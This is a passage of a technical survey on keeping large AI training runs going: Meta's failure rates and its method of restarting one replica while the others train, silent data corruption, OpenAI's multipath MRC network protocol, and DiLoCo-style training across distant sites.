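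Faults in high-bandwidth memory were the largest cause, at 22.9 per cent of the interruptions. For Llama 3, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives 17.2 per cent for memory and 30.1 per cent for faulty GPUs. Memory faults fell slightly, from about 0.65 to 0.53 a day per 1,000 servers, but became the largest cause because Meta had fixed or removed so many faulty GPUs, whose share dropped to 7.4 per cent. Devices on the servers' internal connections, which had caused very few interruptions before, were second at 18.0 per cent.

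To restart quickly, Meta has to find the faulty server among thousands. When one chip stops, the chips exchanging data with it hang, and each stalled exchange holds up others. Meta's software records which exchanges every chip has started and finished, traces the delay back to the exchange that stalled first, and looks for the chip that never joined it or made no progress in it. Salpekar and colleagues tested the software with about 1,500 deliberate faults in jobs of several hundred GPUs, and it identified the faulty server 97.8 per cent of the time.

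Chips and links that slow down without failing are harder to find. Ferrero and colleagues cite measurements in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. Meta finds slow chips by comparing how long each one spends exchanging data with the others. The slowest chip starts each exchange last and doesn't wait for the others, so its times are the shortest.

### A failure every 18 minutes

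For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues give a failure rate of one every 18 minutes and, with ordinary synchronous training, a restart time of 10 minutes. That leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, an effective training time of 44 per cent.

One failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips is 80 a day, many more than the 32,000-chip job would suggest. At eight chips per server, 100,000 chips need 12,500 servers. If these were interrupted at the smaller job's rate of 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers, there would be 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues do not explain the difference, and they describe the 18 minutes as an estimate in one place and as production data in another. Newly installed servers and the network between buildings may fail more often, but the paper lists the causes of failure only for the 32,000-chip job.

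Failure rates also vary widely between clusters. *TrainMover* (2024) quotes a mean time to failure of 7.9 hours for a Meta job on only 1,024 GPUs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips. The last column of the table scales each rate up to 100,000 chips.

| Cluster | Interruptions per 1,000 servers and day | Minutes between interruptions at 100,000 chips |
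|---|---|---|
| Meta, 1,024 chips | 24 | 5 |
| Lablup, 504 chips | 4.9 | 23 |
| Meta, Llama 3, 16,384 chips | 3.8 | 30 |
| Meta, 32,000 chips | 2.3 | 50 |
| Meta, 100,000 chips | 6.4 | 18 |

A failure every 18 minutes is therefore plausible, though Meta's two previous large runs imply much longer gaps. If failures came 50 minutes apart and each restart took 10 minutes, ordinary synchronous training would still make progress 80 per cent of the time.

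However, the 44 per cent figure excludes the training lost in each failure. If the run saved a checkpoint every five minutes, it would repeat an average of 2.5 minutes of work after each failure, and effective training time would drop to 31 per cent.

With 44 per cent of their time spent on useful work, 100,000 chips do as much as 44,000 that never stop, which is only 1.4 times the output of the 32,000-chip job. Beyond a certain size, adding chips reduces total output. Useful work is proportional to N × (1 − R/T), where N is the number of chips, R is the downtime per failure and T is the time between failures, which falls in proportion as N grows. With R fixed at 10 minutes and T at 18 minutes for 100,000 chips, output peaks at 90,000 chips, where the run loses half its time. If a 100,000-chip run failed once every 50 minutes, the peak would be at 250,000 chips. These calculations assume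 evenly spaced failures. Random failures would move the peak higher, because some would occur while the run is already down.

### Why restarts take longer on larger clusters

To keep effective training time constant, Meta would have to speed up restarts in proportion to the size of the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues measured the steps of a restart and found that some take longer as the cluster grows.

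A job first needs a replacement for the failed server. This can take five minutes if the job releases all its GPUs and requests new ones, but keeping a few spare servers ready avoids most of the delay. The GPUs then connect to one another, which took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Loading the checkpoint and starting the training software took about as long on large clusters as on small ones. Finally, the first training step can take several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and load the first batches. The measurements are rough because the group lacked the resources to repeat them at full scale.

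*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) explains why connecting the chips takes so long. Nvidia's standard communication library, NCCL, makes every chip contact the same starting point in turn, so the last of 100,000 waits 100 seconds. Some of its calculations also grow with the square of the number of chips. Beyond 64,000 chips, the queue for incoming connections overflowed, and the system dropped connections without reporting an error.

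Standard NCCL took more than four minutes to start on 96,000 GPUs. Meta's own version was up to 11 times as fast, which would be roughly 25 seconds, but Salpekar and colleagues measured 200 seconds with a version Meta had already customised. The 11-fold gain applies to creating the single group that contains all chips. A job also needs groups for each kind of parallelism, which may explain the difference.

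In early tests for Llama 4, the communication library NCCL used about 10 of each H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, partly because it reserved buffers for exchanges that never took place. Meta cut NCCL's memory use almost in half by reserving buffers only when they were needed.

### A network across several buildings

A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs usually needs several buildings, so Meta joined nearby data centres into one network. Within each building, the racks form zones. Latency between chips in different racks of the same zone is 7 times as high as within a rack. It is 15 times as high between zones and 30 times as high between buildings. The longer routes pass through more switches and longer cables.

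Bandwidth falls less sharply with distance than in the Llama 3 cluster. The links between zones have 1/2.8 of the bandwidth that all chips would need to use them at full speed, compared with 1/7 there. The 1/2.8 ratio also applies between buildings.

Long routes still make it harder to use that bandwidth. To keep a link busy, the data in transit must equal its bandwidth times its latency, so 30 times the latency requires 30 times as much data. NCCL copies messages through a buffer in small pieces, which leaves long links partly idle. Meta's version sends data directly from where the model stores them. It also allows more unconfirmed data on long routes but keeps the limit lower on short ones, because too much data at once would congest the switches. Si and colleagues report that their library made Llama 4's training steps up to 12 per cent faster.

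As with Llama 3, Meta lets only data-parallel traffic cross between buildings.

### Restarting one replica while the others train

This layout also lets Meta avoid stopping the whole cluster. Salpekar and colleagues divided 98,000 H100s in four buildings into 12 replicas of 8,192 chips. Each replica held a complete copy of a dense model with several trillion parameters and trained on its own share of the batch. When a chip fails, only its replica has to restart:

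1. The other replicas wait up to 60 seconds for the failed one, then drop it from the gradient exchange.
2. Each remaining replica checks whether all its chips had finished the exchange. If so, it updates its weights. If not, it discards the gradients and repeats the step.
3. The remaining 11 replicas continue training with a batch that is a twelfth smaller. Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement server, restarts its software and reconnects its chips.
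4. The restarted replica copies the current weights and optimiser data from the healthy ones.
5. It rejoins the gradient exchange, at first with a gradient of zero, and trains normally from the next step.

The zero gradient lets a returning replica catch up while the others keep training. Normally, its copy of the model would be out of date on arrival, because the others would have updated theirs during the transfer. Suppose the returning replica copies the state from the end of step 99 while the other 11 calculate their gradients for step 100. All 12 then take part in the all-reduce. The returning replica has trained on no data in this step and adds only zeros, so the sum is the same as for the other 11 alone. Every replica applies this sum to the same weights, so all 12 finish step 100 with the same model.

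To avoid a delay, the copying must take less than one step, or about 20 seconds. The returning chips therefore fetch their parts of the model directly from chips in healthy replicas, which share the load. The data travel through the servers' ordinary memory and stay off the fast network that carries the training traffic. Since the weights don't change until the end of a step, the healthy chips can share them while training.

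NCCL cannot remove a member from an exchange without restarting everything, so Meta wrote its own all-reduce for the gradients. The server's CPU controls which members take part, and the GPUs move the data. This all-reduce is about as fast as NCCL's and uses two of an H100's 132 cores instead of four. Meta still uses NCCL inside each replica.

Meta still saves the model to permanent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, in case the whole system goes down. An ordinary synchronous run would have to save more often, because with random failures 18 minutes apart on average, it would reach the next checkpoint only about one time in six.

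The method needs more memory per chip because fewer chips share each copy of the training state. A model with two trillion parameters has 32 terabytes of training state, at 16 bytes per parameter. Each chip holds 3.9 gigabytes of it in a replica of 8,192 chips, compared with 0.3 gigabytes if all the chips shared one copy. Meta moves some of the optimiser's data to the servers' ordinary memory to make room. Smaller replicas would lose fewer chips per failure but need still more memory, and Meta settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

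### From 44 to 80 per cent

In the only full-scale test, Salpekar and colleagues shut down one of the 12 replicas. The others stalled for about three minutes, then trained at the same speed per chip as before. The run lost another 100 seconds when the replica returned, for a total of 4.7 minutes.

Half of the first stall was avoidable. A software bug caused 45 seconds of it. Another 45 came from a system that smooths power consumption, which Meta needs because thousands of chips stopping together can change a data centre's demand by tens of megawatts. The group has fixed the bug and found a way to avoid the other delay, but had not yet repeated the test. With both changes, the total stall would be about three minutes, the figure behind the 80 per cent. In every 18 minutes, the whole cluster would train for 8, stall for 3, and run with 11 of its 12 replicas for the other 7:

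(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80%

The published formula has 11/18 instead of 11/12, apparently a misprint, since 11/18 would give 68 per cent. With the stall the group actually measured, the result is 72 per cent. The gain also depends on how often failures happen.

| Minutes between failures | Ordinary restart | Restarting one replica |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 44% | 80% |
| 30 | 67% | 88% |
| 50 | 80% | 93% |

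At 80 per cent, 100,000 chips do 2.6 times the work of the 32,000-chip job, compared with 1.4 times under ordinary restarts. Salpekar and colleagues note that Google has also reported that Gemini's training continued on fewer chips after a local failure.

Training with a changing number of replicas could in principle make the model worse, because each failure changes the batch size. Comparing complete runs on 100,000 chips would cost too much, so the group tested this on 256 H100s, training mixture-of-experts models with three billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens. In the harshest test, three replicas failed together for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more during the failures, but the final loss and test results were practically the same as in runs without failures. Scaling the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas reduced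 the fluctuations.

Salpekar and colleagues conclude that the method should not noticeably harm a full-size model, but they acknowledge that extrapolating to that size is questionable. One specific reason to doubt the extrapolation is that small runs could not predict K2-Horizon's spike counts. Meta's full-scale test was too short to settle the question.

### Silent data corruption

After silent data corruption, a run continues with errors in its weights, and its checkpoints may also contain errors by the time anyone notices. Silent corruption and invalid numerical results caused 37 interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip job, 5.5 per cent of the total. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took between several hours and several days.

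In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters in a two-trillion-parameter model, all in a single expert in one layer, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Salpekar and colleagues found the faulty server by working out which one had handled that part of the model and running diagnostics on it. They also developed a more general test that runs the same small training job repeatedly on identical data, with every calculation set to give repeatable results. Healthy servers produce identical checkpoints, so a server whose checkpoint differs is faulty.

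Meta attributed six of Llama 3's interruptions to silent corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. Developers cannot count cases they never discover, so Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, introduced faults deliberately to see how they affect a model. They simulated defects in the H100's circuits and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong results. In 7,664 complete training runs, each on 16 H100s with one faulty chip, they then reproduced patterns that the chip's own protection had missed. The models were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million and 355 million parameters.

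Between 57 and 76 per cent of runs ended with a perplexity within 1 per cent of a fault-free run's, which the group counted as unchanged quality. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The results for the smaller model show that the outcome depended strongly on the number format.

| Format | Crashed | Finished with changed quality | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16.7% | 11.0% | 72% |
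| BF16 | 26.9% | 6.3% | 67% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 41.9% | 0.5% | 58% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because the FP8 runs that didn't crash stayed closest to normal quality, although FP8 runs also crashed most often. A crash is usually better for a developer than a degraded model, because it reveals the fault and the run can restart from a checkpoint. Degradation may go unnoticed until the end of training.

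Faults in up to 1 per cent of steps had no measurable effect on perplexity. When faults occurred in 5 per cent of steps or more, some runs degraded badly, and early faults did more damage than late ones. With FP16 and a fault in every step, the typical run finished at a perplexity of 28.6, almost exactly the normal value, but the worst 5 per cent of runs ended above 192.

The usual safeguard, which skips an update if the loss is not a valid number, prevented many crashes but could not catch wrong results that were still valid numbers. The loss could also look normal while the weights moved steadily away from those of a healthy run. Some models with near-normal perplexity did worse on two language tests.

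The most dangerous errors were in the activations and in the gradients passed down to earlier layers. Errors in the weight gradients did little harm, partly because the all-reduce averaged them with correct gradients from 15 healthy chips, and a larger cluster would reduce their effect further. But when a developer shards the optimiser's data, each chip calculates the update for its own slice of the weights, and any error in that calculation enters the model without being averaged. This could be how one server in Meta's cluster corrupted 32 neighbouring parameters.

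## OpenAI's network for clusters of more than 100,000 chips

Meta reduced the time lost to failures by restarting only part of a job, while OpenAI redesigned its network so that most broken links and switches no longer stop the job. OpenAI worked with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia to develop Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), a protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths, and published the specification in May 2026. It uses MRC in all its largest clusters of Nvidia GB200s.

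A training step can involve many millions of transfers, and a single late one can hold up the whole job. According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), the most common causes of late transfers are congestion and failed links or devices. When a link fails in a conventional network, the switches have to work out new routes, which OpenAI says can take seconds or tens of seconds. *SRv6 for AI Backends* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, gives tens of milliseconds to just under a second for well-designed networks, and much longer when many routes change. A 10-megabyte transfer takes 0.1 milliseconds at 800 gigabits per second, so even a delay of a tenth of a second is 1,000 times as long as the transfer itself.

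### Two tiers of switches instead of four

In a two-tier network, each tier-0 switch uses half of its k ports for chips and the other half for links to tier-1 switches. Because as much bandwidth leads up as down, all its chips can send data to other parts of the network at full speed. Each tier-1 switch can connect k tier-0 switches, which have k/2 chips each, so the network joins

k × k/2 = k²/2 chips

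With a third tier, k/2 tier-0 switches form a pod of k²/4 chips, and each top switch connects k pods. That makes k³/4 chips.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) applies this to switches with a capacity of 51.2 terabits per second. Such a switch has 64 ports at 800 gigabits per second, the speed of a GB200's network card. Two tiers of these switches can connect up to 2,048 chips, and three tiers can connect up to 65,536. A cluster of 100,000 chips would therefore need a fourth tier, slower links between its parts, or several separate networks.

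The same switch can instead provide 512 ports at 100 gigabits per second. OpenAI splits each card's connection into eight 100-gigabit ports and connects each port to a separate network, called a plane. Each plane joins 131,072 chips with two tiers of 512-port switches. Every chip is on all eight planes, so it keeps its full 800 gigabits per second.

| Network | Ports per switch | Tiers | Most chips | Switches per 1,000 chips |
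|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plane, 800 gigabits | 64 | 2 | 2,048 | 47 |
| One plane, 800 gigabits | 64 | 3 | 65,536 | 78 |
| Four planes, 200 gigabits each | 256 | 2 | 32,768 | 47 |
| Eight planes, 100 gigabits each | 512 | 2 | 131,072 | 47 |

Data pass through at most three switches in a two-tier network, five in a three-tier network and seven in a four-tier network. A broken link between switches also matters less with two tiers, because each tier-0 switch has 256 links leading up instead of 32.

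DeepSeek's eight-plane network for V3 could connect at most 16,384 chips, 2,048 per plane, because each chip was on only one plane. Zhao and colleagues described network cards with a port on every plane as the ideal version of that design.

OpenAI has built clusters with both four and eight planes. One job on a four-plane cluster used 50,000 GPUs, more than the 32,768 in the table. Araujo and colleagues do not explain how the network connected them, but separate planes for each of a server's four network cards would be enough to do it.

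### Spraying packets over many paths

A network card cuts each transfer into packets of a few kilobytes. Most Ethernet clusters for AI use a protocol called RoCE, which lets the card write data directly into the memory of a chip in another server. RoCE sends all packets of a connection along one path, which the switches calculate from the packets' addresses. Several connections can therefore share one link while other links are idle. If 32 connections each took one of 32 links at random, each would have a 63 per cent chance of sharing its link. A connection with a single path could also use only one of the eight planes.

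With MRC, every packet contains a number that determines its plane and its path. The card typically chooses 128 to 256 paths for each connection, spread evenly over the planes, and uses them in turn. When a queue builds up at a switch, the switch marks some packets. The receiver reports the marks to the sender, which avoids the marked packets' paths for a while.

Packets that take different paths can arrive out of order. In RoCE, only the first packet of a message contains the memory address, so the rest must arrive in order. If one is lost, the sender resends it and everything it sent afterwards. MRC puts an address in every packet, so the receiving card can write each one to its place in memory as soon as it arrives. The receiver reports which packets have arrived, and the sender resends only the missing ones. *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (Sohan, Spada and colleagues,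 2026) explains that the receiver also limits how far ahead the sender may go, so that neither card has to keep track of too many packets.

Spraying does not help when several chips send to the same destination at once, because all the packets must cross the same last links. RoCE networks usually handle this by having an overloaded switch signal its neighbours to pause, but the pause can also hold up traffic to other destinations. OpenAI turned pausing off, so an overloaded switch has to discard data. With packet trimming, the switch discards only the packet's contents and forwards the header at high priority, so the receiver can immediately request the packet again.

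Trimming also helps the sender distinguish congestion from a broken link. If neither a packet nor its trimmed header arrives, the card stops using that path, replaces it with a spare one and resends the packet. It then sends test packets along the abandoned path and resumes using it if enough of them get through. Araujo and colleagues say MRC can bypass a failed path within a few tens of microseconds.

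### Fixed routes

OpenAI also turned off the software that switches normally use to find new routes. With that software on, when a link failed, MRC moved traffic to other paths first, and then the switches changed their routes and upset the new balance. Switch software can also fail in ways it does not detect. Araujo and colleagues saw switches stop forwarding packets while their links and control software still appeared to work.

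The sending card now uses a method called SRv6 to specify the whole route. It writes a list of 16-bit switch numbers into the packet's destination address. Each switch finds its own number at the front of the list, removes it by shifting the rest forward, and looks up the next number in a table. Engineers fill in the table when they install the switch and generally never change it.

Fixed routes make faults easier to locate. A monitoring program on every server sends test packets to a switch and back, and together these programs test every link once per millisecond. If packets return from a tier-0 switch but not from the tier-1 switch above it, the fault is in the tier-1 switch or the link between them.

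### Failures during OpenAI's runs

During some runs, several links per minute between tier-0 and tier-1 switches briefly dropped out. OpenAI reports that this had no measurable effect on training. A connection using such a link often lost just one packet. OpenAI now leaves these links in service while technicians repair them.

OpenAI also had to reboot four tier-1 switches while training a recent frontier model, and says it didn't need to coordinate this with the people running the job. In one such case, described by Araujo and colleagues, a switch stopped forwarding during a job on 75,000 GPUs, and about a quarter of the connections lost a total of roughly 580,000 packets. Throughput dipped briefly and recovered before the reboot, which had no effect.

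Before MRC, a failed link between a chip's network card and its tier-0 switch ended the job. Now a card that loses one of its eight ports loses an eighth of its maximum rate, and the job continues. OpenAI says training usually slows by much less than that, and that most of these links recover within a minute. The card takes longer to adapt to this failure than to a failed link between switches, typically a few seconds, because it has to move all its connections off the port and get the other cards to do the same.

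The 50,000-GPU job had a more serious fault. A transceiver, the part that converts between electrical and optical signals, malfunctioned on a tier-0 switch and repeatedly interrupted the switch's links to four servers, three of which were part of the job. Each network card had four ports, so each affected card could lose a quarter of its bandwidth. The whole job's throughput fell by about 25 per cent for a minute. The job therefore lost the equivalent of 15 seconds of training, whereas restarting a job on 100,000 chips takes 10 minutes, according to Meta.

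If the transceiver on the network card fails, the card loses all its ports at once, because they share it. MRC cannot maintain the card's connections when this happens. Araujo and colleagues say such failures happen in large runs but are rare.

All this evidence comes from companies that developed MRC. They compare it with their experience of earlier networks and do not publish the MFU or the effective training time of the runs, so outsiders cannot calculate how much training time MRC saves.

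### Tests against ordinary RoCE

MRC delivered about 770 gigabits per second between two servers with 800-gigabit cards, or 96 per cent of the maximum. In a test on 42,000 GPUs, in which each server exchanged large messages with a neighbour, it reached up to 92 of a possible 100 gigabytes per second per card. Disabling 20 links between switches, one after another, hardly changed transfer speed.

Araujo and colleagues had no large cluster on which to compare MRC with RoCE, so they used 64 GPUs with 400-gigabit cards. Both networks used the same GPUs, cards and switches, but the RoCE network had one plane and the MRC network had four planes of 100 gigabits each. In large all-reduces, RoCE with one connection per transfer generally reached only half the possible speed. Splitting each transfer over 16 connections made RoCE faster, but MRC was still faster with one connection per transfer.

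The group then made the cards discard packets at random. At a loss rate of 0.1 per cent, large all-reduces barely slowed over MRC but performed poorly over RoCE. At 1 per cent, RoCE was almost unusable and MRC reached about a third of its intended speed. RoCE did better in large all-to-all exchanges, where a loss of 0.1 per cent made little difference because other connections kept sending while one recovered.

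A smaller test with 16 servers measured how congestion spreads. Seven servers sent data to the same destination while another connection used an idle server in the same rack. That connection slowed by about 25 per cent with RoCE on a single path, but did not slow down with MRC.

### InfiniBand and other Ethernet designs

The MRC paper does not compare MRC with InfiniBand. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) offers indirect evidence from simulations of models answering requests over a single 400-gigabit switch. With the same congestion control method, average times over InfiniBand and RoCE differed by at most 3 per cent. RoCE was 24 to 36 per cent slower with DCQCN, an older method that the MRC group also used for its RoCE tests. Part of MRC's advantage may therefore come from a weak baseline. But DCQCN does not explain the collisions between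 connections, which also occurred without it.

The strongest comparison with another Ethernet design comes from Nvidia, which helped develop MRC but also sells a competing system. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz et al., 2026) describes a network in which the card chooses only the plane and controls congestion separately on each one, while the switches choose each packet's path. In a test with four simultaneous all-to-all exchanges on 32 servers, Spectrum-X reached about 92 gigabytes per second, while a scheme in which one number determines both plane and path, as in MRC, fluctuated between 55 and 80. However, the paper does not name MRC, and the version tested may lack some of MRC's features.

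Nvidia's design may also cope better when one plane is slower than the others. MRC replaces a bad path with another on the same plane, so a plane that lost many links would hold back the rest. Araujo and colleagues acknowledge this but have not seen it happen in production. Khashab and colleagues reproduced the problem on hardware by removing three quarters of the uplinks from one switch on each of two planes. With a single congestion control for all planes, bandwidth in one test fell from 94.5 to 47.3 gigabytes per second, while Spectrum-X still reached 93.7.

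After a card's port failed, Spectrum-X recovered in under 3 milliseconds. The only figure reported from a similar test of MRC is an interruption of less than a second. The difference could matter in large clusters. In Nvidia's simulation of 256,000 chips with frequent failures, the slowest exchanges took 20 per cent longer if cards recovered within 10 milliseconds, but 260 per cent longer if recovery took 300 milliseconds.

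Meta published its own protocol in August 2026. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring and colleagues, 2026) also sprays packets, writes them to memory out of order and works without pausing. It limits the data in transit separately for each path, so a congested path can slow down without holding back the whole connection.

### What MRC leaves unchanged

MRC does nothing about failures in the chips themselves, such as the memory faults that caused the most interruptions in Meta's 32,000-chip job.

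MRC also doesn't increase the total bandwidth available to each chip, which depends on the number and speed of the network cards. Eight 100-gigabit ports carry no more than one 800-gigabit port. Doddapaneni (2026) says in *Next Gen Networking Transport for Large Scale AI Training* that AMD's next card will allow up to 2.4 terabits per second per GPU if a server has several cards for each GPU. With a single 800-gigabit card, a B200 would have to do about 22,500 FLOP for every byte it exchanges over the cluster network, nine times as many as over NVLink.

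MRC can reduce the time packets spend in queues, and packets cross fewer switches in a network with fewer tiers, but signals still take about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre. In OpenAI and Microsoft's tests, a tiny message took 5.1 microseconds between cards on the same tier-0 switches and 6.5 microseconds through tier 1. Between sites 1,000 kilometres apart, the fibre alone would add 5 milliseconds, more than 700 times the tier-1 delay.

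## Training across distant sites: DiLoCo and the runs built on it

Developers have a strong reason to train across distant sites anyway, because a single site can run out of electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* lists xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis at 350 megawatts, with plans for 1.5 gigawatts, about as much as the largest aluminium smelters use. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, five gigawatts is hard to supply in one place in the United States, but easier across several counties or states. A site can also run out of cooling or floor space, as Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* explains. Epoch AI sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expected developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

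*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes companies that connect their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. Companies can pay for dedicated fibre, which is up to a thousand times faster than the links communities have to use.

### What one exchange costs

Suppose two sites each hold a full copy of a model with 70 billion parameters and train it by ordinary data parallelism. After every step, each site sends the other its 16-bit gradients, which come to 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. Over a link of 1 gigabit per second, each exchange takes almost 19 minutes. The 44-day example for Llama 3 70B had about 3.75 million steps of one second each, so the exchanges alone would take 133 years.

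Distance adds very little to the transfer time. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to make a round trip between sites 1,000 kilometres apart, less than a hundred-thousandth of that time. Even at 400 gigabits per second, the transfer takes 2.8 seconds, 280 times as long as the round trip. Bandwidth is therefore the tighter limit for exchanges made once per step.

Tensor parallelism has to stay inside a site even if the link between sites has high bandwidth. A model with 80 layers needs 320 all-reduces per microbatch, and at 10 milliseconds of latency each, the delay alone would add 3.2 seconds to a one-second step.

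### How DiLoCo works

Google DeepMind's answer to the bandwidth problem is to exchange results much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, short for Distributed Low-Communication, describe the following procedure:

1. All sites start a round with the same weights, and each has its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps with a version of Adam.
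3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The difference, called the outer gradient, sums up what it learned in H steps.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and calculate the average.
5. A separate outer optimiser applies the average to the weights from the start of the round, and all sites begin the next round with the result.

If a weight starts a round at 1.00 and ends it at 0.90 at one site and 0.94 at the other, the outer gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. Subtracting this from the starting weight gives 0.92, the average of the two sites' weights. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, so a weight moves further if successive rounds push it in the same direction. In the group's tests, averaging without momentum and using Adam as the outer optimiser both worked worse.

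Each exchange is as large as before, but with H = 500 the example needs only 7,500 of them. They take 97 days in total instead of 133 years. The chips would still be idle more than two thirds of the time, because 1,120 seconds of waiting would follow each 500 seconds of training.

### What the model loses

The sites' models drift apart during a round, so DiLoCo does not produce the same result as ordinary training. The original experiment trained a model with 150 million parameters across eight simulated sites, with 500 local steps per round (H = 500). It switched to DiLoCo after 24,000 steps of ordinary training, but using DiLoCo from the start raised the final perplexity by only about 0.1.

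| Method | Training text | Elapsed time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Ordinary training, batch 8 times as large | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight sites | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One site, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo beat ordinary training with the same compute while communicating 500 times less. But that baseline used a larger batch, which made it a weak comparison. The last row shows that the model could learn more from the same amount of text in smaller batches, so the larger batch was probably above the critical size. Adding sites also soon brought little benefit, as going from 8 to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

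In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison by tuning the learning rate and batch size separately for DiLoCo and ordinary training. They did this at seven model sizes up to 2.4 billion parameters, then used the trends to choose settings for models with 4 and 10 billion. All but the smallest model were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and H was 30. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was with DiLoCo than with ordinary training.

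| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

Closing even these small gaps would take a noticeably larger model, because the loss falls slowly with size. In the group's fit for ordinary training, the loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.095. A developer would need a model about 12 per cent larger to make up for a loss 1.1 per cent higher, and about 25 per cent more compute if the training text grows in proportion.

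The gap shrank steadily as models grew to 2.4 billion parameters, but with four sites it did not shrink further between 4 and 10 billion. DiLoCo had a small advantage with two sites, but at 10 billion parameters a single site that applied the outer optimiser to its own progress did just as well, so a developer with one large cluster could get the same benefit.

DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, which helps keep more chips busy. But the best total batch size grew only as the number of sites to the power 0.34. Eight sites together should therefore use about twice the batch of one site training alone, so each would do about a quarter of the work per step that the lone site does.

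Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth that larger models would need. For Llama 3 405B, with steps of 26 seconds, ordinary training needs 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95 per cent of the time. DiLoCo needs 34 with H = 100 and 13 with H = 300. The required bandwidth falls by much less than a factor of H, probably because ordinary training can send gradients during the backward pass, while the original DiLoCo stops computing during each exchange.

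### Sending fewer bits without stopping

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the time sites spend waiting for data from each other, using three changes. The sites exchange only three layers at a time, on a rotating schedule. They keep training while those layers are in transit, then blend the result into their updated weights. They also send each number in 4 bits, as a sign and a power of two, but add the numbers up in 32 bits.

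In the 70-billion-parameter example, 4-bit numbers reduce an exchange from 140 to 35 gigabytes. Three of the 80 layers then take about ten seconds to send at 1 gigabit per second. With H = 500, a site has to send three layers only about every 18 seconds, so the link keeps up and the chips never wait. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, letting training run up to ten steps ahead of the exchange raised the loss by less than 0.2 per cent. In principle, the 44-day run would still take 44 days. However, the group's largest tests synchronised every 100 steps, which would require almost 3 gigabits per second in this example.

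The group trained a model with one billion parameters on 250 billion tokens, using two sites. The new method exchanged 11 terabytes of data, compared with 4,418 for ordinary training, and reached the same loss of 2.45. It scored slightly better on two language tests and about two points worse on a third.

DiLoCo needs extra memory to store the weights from the start of each round and the outer momentum. The group calculates that this takes 67 per cent more memory than ordinary training, not counting gradients and activations. Exchanging a few layers at a time avoids most of the increase on the chips, because the servers can keep the extra data for the other layers in ordinary memory. A model with 100 billion parameters then needs only about 2 per cent more memory on the chips.

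A newer version also lets sites train without waiting for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program that merges updates from sites running at their own pace, so a site can fail or use older chips without slowing the rest. Meta's method of restarting one replica has a similar purpose, but it keeps the healthy replicas synchronized.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. Gemma 4 models trained this way averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 per cent for ordinary training. When Google simulated a high rate of hardware failure, Decoupled DiLoCo was doing useful training 88 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the ordinary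 method.

### INTELLECT-1: ten billion parameters on three continents

The company Prime Intellect tested DiLoCo on the public internet in October and November 2024. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day run that trained a dense model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. Thirty contributors together lent up to 14 servers at a time, each with eight H100s. The links between servers carried between 0.5 and 4 gigabits per second.

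Each server held a full copy of the model and trained alone for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes. The servers then exchanged outer gradients at 8 bits per number, which took 400 times less traffic than exchanging 32-bit gradients after every step.

| Servers in | Median exchange | Share of time computing | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange, for comparison | – | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
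| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

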